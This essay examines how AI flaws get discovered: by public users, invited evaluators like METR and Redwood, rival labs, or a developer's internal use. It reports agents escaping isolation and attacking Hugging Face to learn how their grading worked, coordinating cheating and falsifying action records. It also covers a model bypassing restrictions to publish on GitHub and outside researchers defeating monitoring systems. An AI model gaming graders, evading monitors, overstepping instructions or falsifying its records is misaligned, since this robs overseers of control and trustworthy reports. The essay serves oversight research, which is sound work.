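OpenAI then looked at where the creatures appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. The reward signal for that personality gave higher scores to answers with creatures in them, and later training had spread the creature references to the other personalities.

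A few test conversations would not have revealed such a precise pattern. Scale helped OpenAI find the cause after users and one researcher had drawn attention to the symptom. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and when employees began testing it, they noticed the goblins immediately because they knew what to look for. If the staff had a blind spot, it made them unlikely to notice the flaw, but not unable to.

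However, no one at OpenAI had much reason to defend the goblins. The flattery in GPT-4o had come with better ratings and more frequent use, so staff who noticed it had to argue against a result the company wanted.

### Which flaws become public stories

These cases are a biased sample, because people notice flaws that show up in conversation, such as flattery, stray Thai characters or too many mentions of goblins, but not what a model does out of their sight. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, models still in training wrote working summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes from users.

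Flaws that a developer catches before release also rarely become public stories. GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent exception. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) reports that the model was not always honest about its actions and pressed ahead without asking permission. Suppose that a developer's own tests catch 95 of a model's 100 flaws, users find four more, and one remains undiscovered. If the company publishes explanations only of the four that users found, a reader might conclude that the tests were useless.

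Because of this bias, we can't use these stories to estimate what share of flaws only the public can find. The bias matters less for comparisons within a single case. Staff, trial users and the public all used the same GPT-4o update, and the reasons they reacted differently don't depend on how many other flaws OpenAI had quietly fixed. But such comparisons still rely largely on the developers' own accounts of what they knew. Reporters had to interview employees to learn that the GPT-4o testers had discussed sycophancy by name.

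## Flaws that small independent teams found

When a small outside team finds a flaw that a company missed, the reason can't be that many people used the model, but it could be the team's skill, time or access rather than its independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate things an evaluator needs.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house could start a "rogue deployment". A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

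Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. Each company also described what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI agents, and how quickly its research was progressing. METR also used published documents and ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's infrastructure. It then considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to go rogue.

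METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategy. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete the work or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

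The companies already knew some of this because they had supplied the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report where agents acted against their users' intentions. METR took these from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites the report's finding that 16% of apparently successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating or similar misconduct. The last column of the table is inferred from the source of each piece of evidence.

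| Evidence | Where METR got it | New to the company concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rely on AI for much of their coding and research | The companies | No |
| Agents deceived people or overstepped their instructions in 44 incidents | Public documents, companies' private reports, METR's tests | Only the incidents from METR's tests could be |
| Agents cheated in 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks | METR's tests | Probably the figure, but not the tendency |
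| A person could get past Anthropic's monitoring of its agents with modest effort | A METR researcher working inside Anthropic | Probably |
| Agents misbehaved in similar ways at rival companies | METR's comparison | Yes, where it drew on rivals' private reports |

The fourth row comes closest to a flaw that a company had missed. The METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the monitors. A real AI would find this harder to do, because the monitors can read an agent's reasoning. They could not read the researcher's notes, and METR says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read them. Someone at Anthropic had proposed the exercise, so the company at least suspected that its monitors needed testing.

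The fifth row shows that an outside reviewer can compare incidents across companies, a benefit that doesn't depend on a fresh perspective or better incentives. A company can study its own incidents carefully and still not know whether its rivals have had the same ones. METR could compare them because four competitors were each willing to tell it things they would not tell one another.

### Two visitors at OpenAI

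METR carried out a similar test at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. One researcher from each group spent three weeks in July and August 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

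This is probably the clearest case of independence without scale. Two people found flaws in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built, and OpenAI took the flaws seriously enough to fix them. But the two also had three weeks to attack the system, and OpenAI let them see its internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. Without a matching test by equally skilled OpenAI engineers, we can't attribute the findings to independence alone. The two also tested the system after OpenAI had had a chance to fix the flaws its own staff could easily spot.

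Specialist skill seems more important in a case from 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the government team at first thought nobody could exploit them. Further work showed that an attacker who knew both ordinary computer security and how to mislead AI agents could do so. The attack worked about half the time.

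The product was already public when the team did much of this work, but ordinary users were unlikely to find the flaw by booking flights or filling in forms. A skilled attacker might have found it, but would have had no reason to tell OpenAI. Still, the case provides little evidence about incentives or shared assumptions, because OpenAI could have hired people with the same mix of skills.

### The attack on Hugging Face

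Staff at the company under attack, rather than users or invited evaluators, were the first to report the most serious incident of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its network. The company's security software, which uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not yet know which model was responsible.

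OpenAI disclosed later that month that the agents were its own. It had been testing them on a set of hacking tasks, and they had escaped from their isolated computers. It then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, after a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

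Wijk and colleagues described a much larger incident than the early public accounts had. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) summarised what was known in late July as the escape of a single agent that went undetected for days. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

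Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's disclosure, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible, and many agents had realised this. They divided the cheating between them, and some knowingly risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside their instructions.

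If agents are only looking for the answers, a developer can fix the problem by hiding them better. But agents that will attack another company to learn how they are being graded may keep causing trouble wherever they believe someone is grading them.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI learned from the visitors. OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived, and it published its report on the same day as theirs. Its report drew partly on their work, so comparing the two can't show what OpenAI would have found alone. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that OpenAI's 38-page report touched on the full two months of the incident, while METR's 91-page report covered a much shorter period in more depth.

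Scale doesn't explain the discovery either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and its own computers held their messages and private reasoning. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim and had its own security records and a strong reason to study them. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A company can still learn about an unreleased model's flaws from a victim, but only after the model has done harm.

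Accounts differ on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The Indian Express reports that agents hacked through several systems for two months without anyone realising. Senator Josh Hawley, in a letter described in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, claims that OpenAI had learned of rogue behaviour and let the agents continue for weeks. If nobody had noticed, the case would be evidence that the company needed better monitoring or new reviewers. If staff had noticed and let the agents continue, it would be closer to the GPT-4o update, where recognising the flaw was not the main problem. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this because the earlier events were outside the scope OpenAI had set.

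### How more data changed the investigation

OpenAI planned for the investigators to stay two days. It invited them back twice, for two more days each time, after their draft reports raised questions about the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records, some overlapping with the first set, that covered the vast majority of agents that had used the main message board.

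The same three people substantially revised their account after a third visit. On the earlier visits, for instance, they thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the group's work. By then they had more data and more time, and OpenAI had raised the limit on how quickly they could analyse the data, but their independence and skills had not changed.

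The independent researchers could not examine everything they wanted to. OpenAI had shut down the internal model that carried out most of the attack, so neither they nor OpenAI's own researchers could question it or rerun it. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents did and why. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

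Access to a company's records is less useful if the model being investigated can change them. Most of the records the investigators examined were missing some activity, and in about 7% an agent had falsified the record of an action. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious tests, but they acknowledged that they might have missed more skilful ones.

### Rival laboratories test each other

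In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and in August both published reports called *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The testers had not built the models they tested and did not answer to the company that had. But they worked for a competitor under similar commercial pressures, and probably had similar training.

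Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. Models from both companies sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models often declined to answer, up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

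The reports don't show that a few new testers found what OpenAI's staff and millions of users had missed in the more than a year that GPT-4o had been public. OpenAI may already have known about these tendencies, and users trying to do harm would not have complained that the model was too helpful. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards that customers would normally encounter, so the results describe the models more than the products.

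The exercise does show that rivals can run useful tests on each other's models without being impartial. A competitor may even have a stronger reason than a neutral auditor to look for flaws, although in this case both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models. To measure what the outside testers added, each developer could have sealed a list of the flaws it knew about before the other began testing. Any serious flaw the testers found that wasn't on the list would then count as a discovery.

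### Access as a rival explanation

Some researchers would explain much of the difference between good and bad audits by what the auditors can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate three kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors put questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer does.
- **White-box access** also lets them examine the numbers inside the model, follow how it processes a question, and retrain it to see what changes.
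- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and used the model, such as its training data, its code and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead auditors. A model that behaves well on every question they try may still behave badly on one they didn't think of, and its answers alone won't show which parts of the system cause the bad behaviour. With white-box access, auditors can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, because they can calculate which changes to a question push the model towards a bad answer. They can also lightly retrain the model to see whether it still has an ability it appears to have lost. Training records may help them decide where to look.

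White-box access could make a model easier to steal, so Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or through software that lets them run these tests without copying the model. METR and Redwood accepted a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the researchers who tested its monitoring used company devices that stayed in the building.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested the importance of access in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it.

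The model's aim was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for the user. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on made-up documents about these biases, then taught it to exploit most of them and not to reveal why. The model also exploited the biases that it had only seen described in the documents. An auditor might therefore notice chocolate in a savoury recipe without connecting it to the oddities in the model's computer code.

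Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the aim. Their methods included questioning the model, searching the data, and looking inside the model for patterns associated with particular ideas. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not identify the aim.

Four teams are very few, so this supports the access explanation less strongly than it appears to. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams also had both the model's internals and its data, so their success can't show which of the two they needed. The training data was especially revealing because it contained documents explaining the biases the model was supposed to exploit. Training data is unlikely to contain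 an explanation of a flaw that develops by accident.

Unlike in a real audit, the game's organisers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a team had found the flaw or only something that looked suspicious. But the game compared different levels of access and did not compare insiders with outsiders. Independence could therefore still be very important, as long as independent reviewers have enough access to make use of it.

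Access also doesn't easily explain why outsiders find things a company missed, since the company nearly always has more of it. It better explains why invited evaluators find things the public can't. The visitors who tested OpenAI's monitoring needed to see the system, but its builders could see it too, so something else must explain why the visitors found what the builders had missed. Time set aside for the search, specialist skill and a fresh view are all plausible explanations, but we can't tell from this case which of them mattered. The way companies divide their work may be part of the answer, because an outsider with wide access might see records from several teams whose own members each see only a part.

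METR has asked for independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. These kinds of access would have been the most useful after the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators at OpenAI had neither for the model behind most of it. In the auditing game, the teams that had both found the hidden aim.

### Working on the developer's terms

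METR depended on the developer in all its reviews, as invited evaluators usually do, including in its newer study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The study was about the speed of progress, but its terms resembled those of the reviews that looked for flaws.

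| Review | What the evaluators had | The company's influence on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Each could withdraw without explanation before approving its information, and could redact that information, but could not veto the report |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR could state whether anything important was missing |
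| Tests of OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | Only a broad summary became public, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's speed of progress | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus interviews | Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates |

METR says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced which redactions it challenged in the Frontier Risk Report, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Companies could also withdraw quietly, which could have hidden more than any redaction. If a company had left after seeing an alarming draft, readers of the final report would not have known that it had taken part. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders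 after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions in both cases.

Redactions mainly hurt the public. OpenAI received the full 61-page report on its monitoring and could fix the flaws, even though the public saw only a summary. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the public may have learned much more from the study than Anthropic did.

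Limits on scope are more serious because they can stop evaluators from finding a flaw at all. They also make a clean result less informative than a bad one. If two visiting evaluators find a flaw in a company's monitoring, the flaw is real whatever rules they worked under, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in a place the company already knew was safe. These reviews are therefore better evidence that small teams can find flaws than of how many flaws remain.

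The investigators' choice of tools is harder to excuse. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the attackers in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI let them use it for free, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They had six days to examine roughly 1,300 records, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each record had been only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would have needed more than 30 years to finish them.

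Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to accept the attackers' view of their own actions. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and the copy of Sol that wrote up the episode did not plainly call this deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The second review made the error worse because both copies had the same blind spot.

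The model may also have misled them on purpose. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage, though he thinks investigators of future incidents probably will have one.

A different company's model might at least have missed different things. But using one can be hard, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the same attack. The commercial models it first tried refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from hackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, so it also avoided sending confidential data to another company. OpenAI could let outside investigators bring such a model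 onto its premises. The investigators could then run two unrelated models on the same records and study the cases where the results differed.

Longer stays would ease the shortage of time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has chosen more freedom instead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the company pays for its own public assessments and decides what to conclude from them. In 25 scenarios where models could score well without doing the task, they cheated at rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers could not have stopped Gray Swan from publishing those figures, but they could have prevented the tests by keeping their models in-house. Most of the agents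 that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model kept in-house.

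## Whether heavy internal use can replace outside use

Engineers at a closed project can write code with its models every day and run thousands of AI agents alongside them. The project may collect more records of real use than some companies that sell to the public, but every user will be an employee or an AI that the project controls. Heavy internal use can make up for the lack of outside users only if staff and agents encounter the flaws that outsiders would have encountered, and recognise them.

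### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argued in April 2025 that companies should not secretly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically kept a new capability to themselves for three to nine months, and expected them to wait longer once AI could speed up their own research. During that period, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of the first group's concerns to act on.

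Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to the problem. He is counting researchers who study the models and check the company's safety arguments, not customers who chat with the models. If a secret project has 30 such researchers, that would mean 300 to 30,000. He doesn't explain how he arrived at this range, but it fits his suggestion that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers access.

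How much the extra people would help depends on how hard a flaw is to notice. Suppose each person who examines the model has a one in a thousand chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that everyone misses it is 97% with 30 people, 74% with 300, and 5% with 3,000. The low end of Kokotajlo's range would therefore modestly improve the chance of finding this flaw, while the middle would make it very likely that somebody found it.

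This part of the argument is about how many people examine the model, so a large company could answer some of it by letting more of its own staff do so. The rest is about bias. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge to want to believe that they haven't been taking huge risks and that the safety methods they approved were sound. Involving more employees wouldn't change that. Openness wouldn't fully change it either, since he accepts that the same few biased people would still make the decisions, though in front of more critics.

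Numbers and bias also matter for different kinds of misalignment. One kind on Kokotajlo's list is a model that behaves well until its circumstances change. Staff could find this problem by using the model in enough different ways. Another is a model that does exactly what its creators intended but reflects their vanity or recklessness too strongly. Employees who share those vices could use such a model for years and think it was working perfectly.

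### A project the size of the Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, and they settled the question with calculations. He expects equally serious disputes inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

Years earlier, people debating secret AI research online had drawn a more reassuring lesson from the same history. The Manhattan Project involved a large share of the West's physicists, and its scientific leaders opposed rules that would have kept one team from knowing what another was doing. The commenters argued that a project with that much talent needs less outside review because its members can check one another's work. They added that no AI project was close to that size, so secrecy in AI was still a problem. The largest AI companies now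 employ thousands of people, which makes the comparison harder to dismiss.

But a large staff helps only if its members can examine the model and talk freely about it. Kokotajlo's few dozen are the people secrecy rules would let in. If a company has 5,000 employees and shows its newest model to 30 of them, it has 30 reviewers. Showing the model to everyone would make it hard to keep secret. The Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress, as Kokotajlo points out, yet the Soviet Union still learned about it.

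The project's size didn't make its physicists independent, either, because they all worked for the same government towards the same wartime goal. They could catch one another's arithmetic mistakes, but would have been less likely to challenge an assumption that had led them all to join the project.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

The best evidence that a company can learn from its own use of a model comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI began with limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model soon misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed. It often kept trying to get past restrictions, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

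In one case, OpenAI ran the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. Contest entrants were instructed to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model got round its restrictions to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited it.

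Those contestants were outsiders who saw the product of a serious flaw but had little chance of recognising it. They didn't know what OpenAI had told the model, so they saw only a good idea. People who can read a model's instructions are much better than the public at noticing when the model oversteps them.

OpenAI paused access while it turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. During the pause it also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps may have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited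 access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The case supports the scale view, although limited use was enough because the tasks were longer and more open-ended than those in the existing tests. It is not entirely clear how much ordinary work contributed, since the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation and OpenAI doesn't say whether an employee or an automatic monitor first noticed it. OpenAI also had a strong reason to take the flaw seriously, because a model that publishes confidential results is a problem for the company itself.

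### Replaying employees' work

A closed project could also use deployment simulation, replaying its own employees' sessions instead of customers' conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. They replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5 to see how it would behave on the same tasks.

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they run commands, edit files and contact other services. If an untested model did these things on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test was supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model make up the response that each tool would have given. To keep the responses realistic, they gave it four things:

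- the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past responses from the same kinds of tools
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. Without the four aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

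The simulation also passed a check on its accuracy. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model, it misbehaved about as often as in the real sessions. This is good evidence that the simulated tools were realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast about a new model. The judge and the simulated tools were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed unrealistic details that a different model would detect.

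A bigger difficulty is that the original session becomes less useful as the new model's behaviour departs from it. If the old model stopped after one failed command and the new one keeps trying for six hours, the recording covers very little of what the new model does. OpenAI's long-running model would probably have been hard to simulate for this reason. The method may work worst when a new model is unusually persistent, which is also when its developer most needs a warning.

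The method doesn't require customers, so a closed project could copy it completely. But the project would get only the results that concern staff. The forecasts for ChatGPT came from a separate set of conversations that excluded employees.

### What staff leave for customers to find

Software companies call using their own products "eating your own dog food", and they don't always manage it. Dunne and Malone mention in *Social dogfood* that Google executives credited Gmail's success to months of testing by most of the company's employees. Yahoo's chief executive complained in a leaked memo that only a quarter of staff were willing to use the company's email at work.

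Dunne and Malone, of Maynooth University in Ireland, examined about 2,000 faults from January 2015 to October 2016 in an online service for business messaging and video calls. Four in-house teams tested the service, and developers, support staff and other employees also reported faults. Customers still reported 81% of the faults found after release.

Almost all the customers' reports concerned features that didn't work as they should. These accounted for 77% of all the faults found after release, while customers' reports of slow performance accounted for 1% and their reports of security faults rounded to zero. Most of the faults that customers found were in the lowest of three severity categories. The company's own specialists found most of the performance and security faults before release.

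Customers still found many everyday faults, even though the company had four test teams and its own employees used the product. These figures don't show that customers were better at spotting faults, because staff had already removed the ones they could find and there were probably many more customers. If AI is similar, the flaws a closed project missed would mostly be ordinary ones of modest severity, and it could still find many specialist flaws by hiring specialists. That is a lot to infer from one product, especially one that, unlike many AI models, always responded the same way to the same input.

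A brief trial with outsiders would have recovered only part of the loss. Dunne and Malone recommend testing a product for two weeks before release with staff and a varied group of recruits. In their data, only about 52% of the faults found in the first four weeks after a release turned up in the first two. If recruits found faults at the same pace as customers, a two-week trial would therefore miss nearly half of the faults found in the first four weeks of public use.

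### Why Anthropic's staff missed three faults

A more recent case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company's staff also use. In March 2026 customers began to report that it was getting worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. It eventually traced them to three changes:

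- On 4 March it reduced the amount of reasoning that the model did by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse answers in return for much shorter waits. Customers preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The model then kept losing its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
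- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short, after several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Some staff had been using Anthropic's version for testing new features instead of the public one that customers use. The company has promised that more staff will use the public version. The difference between versions only partly explains why the bug was hard to reproduce. An internal experiment made it harder, but so did a change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

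The cases differ in how strongly they support the claim that a company needs outsiders. Only customers could say whether they would rather wait longer for a better answer. Anthropic could have caught the effect of the shorter messages with the broader tests it ran afterwards. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test missed the bug, but Anthropic later found that a newer model, Opus 4.7, could spot it when given enough of the surrounding files, though Opus 4.6 could not. A better reviewer inside the company might therefore have been enough. But the company credits customers who sent in specific examples with making the fixes possible.

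All three were product faults rather than alignment failures. A closed project would not have the same mismatch between versions, because its staff would be the only users and there would be no separate public version. They might still miss a bug that appears only after an hour's break if none of them happened to work that way.

### AI agents as users and reviewers

AI agents can use a model far more than people can. A company could have agents talk to its model or work with it around the clock, and have other agents read the results. Even a small closed project could then use its model an enormous number of times. This would also seem to answer Kokotajlo's point about brainpower, since a few dozen people could supervise thousands of AI reviewers.

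But the agents have to recognise a flaw. If a company trains all its models in a similar way, a reviewer may have learned the same bad habit as the model it is reviewing, and so fail to notice it. The agents would then miss the same flaws more often than human colleagues do, because people's backgrounds vary more.

Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four laboratories, using GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. They caution that it may have been "marking its own homework" when it judged other OpenAI models. When they repeated the comparison with o3, an older OpenAI model, as the judge, only five of the 105 possible pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore barely depends on which of these two OpenAI models is the judge, but this test would not detect a preference that both judges share.

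A model from another company would provide a better check. A closed project could avoid showing anything to outsiders by running a rival's downloadable model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did to investigate the attack on its network. The rival's model might still have learned from much of the same text, and it might be too weak to follow what a more capable model was doing. Even so, this may be the easiest way for a secretive company to get a little independent scrutiny.

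### Borrowing the public's conversations

A company with no customers could replay other people's conversations, such as those in WildChat, a free public collection from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three recent OpenAI models, their estimates of how often the models misbehaved in real use were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

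GPT-5.1 sometimes pretended to search the web while doing sums, a habit called calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll found that it did this about as often in replayed WildChat conversations as in real use, although people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed. A closed project with the same model could therefore have seen the flaw without any customers. But Sheahan and Carroll's graders already had calculator hacking on their list, and a project that didn't know to look for it might not have recognised it.

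WildChat has obvious gaps. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. People also knew that their conversations would become public, so they may have avoided the private subjects that matter most for mental health. Estimates based on WildChat were also far worse for agent-related behaviour. That result comes from a comparison with ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much rarer than in Codex, so WildChat's accuracy for a real coding agent remains unknown.

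A closed project could fill the last of these gaps with its employees' sessions, which are largely agent work. Together, the two sources would cover much of what people do with AI. But the project would have no good way to check the resulting estimates. OpenAI knows that its WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 because it could compare them with hundreds of thousands of real conversations. A company without customers would have to guess whether its estimates were off by a factor of two or fifty.

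A closed project would also depend on other companies for current data. People use AI differently than they did in 2024, and their use will change again as models improve. Before the project can use conversations with newer models, another company has to release those models, and their users have to agree to share what they write.

### Automated auditing

Automated auditing requires no real users. Anthropic's tool Petri has an AI invent long conversations designed to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people, resisting oversight or trying to avoid shutdown. A closed project could run it as often as its budget allowed.

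Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat ranking with published results from Petri. For the 11 models in both, the two methods agreed on which model behaved better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll identified some models in the Petri results by their release dates, so a few identifications may be wrong.

Such close agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists of ordinary chats while Petri tests for rare and serious misbehaviour. Models that behave well in everyday conversation may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. If so, a closed project could learn about serious flaws from ordinary data. But Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failings, such as making up facts or going along with requests too readily. In that case, a company could get a good score for a model that was still dangerous in rare situations. Sheahan and Carroll don't know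 which explanation is right.

Models may also detect that the conversations are tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it in 62% and 76% of cases in two other groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Petri was not among those tests, but it also relies on invented situations. This is less of a problem when staff give a model real work. An automated auditor is more useful for situations that staff would never create or could not create safely.

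### Which flaws internal use could catch

Internal use is a poor substitute for public use when a flaw mainly harms people in conversation. Few employees will confide in a model at work, none will ask it for help in a language that nobody at the company speaks, and replayed chats can't show harm that builds up over weeks. If a project keeps its models internal, these flaws won't hurt anyone outside unless it later lets the public talk to them. Flattery could still affect the staff, because researchers who ask a model whether their safety plan is sound need to hear when it isn't.

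Staff are much better placed to find the mistakes agents make at work. In a closed project, employees give the model the work it will actually do, and the company can read the instructions, the private reasoning and the results. The company also suffers when an agent deletes the wrong files or ignores an order. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model suggests that a company can find such flaws quickly and improve its safeguards. Internal use is less reliable for detecting damage outside the company, since the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

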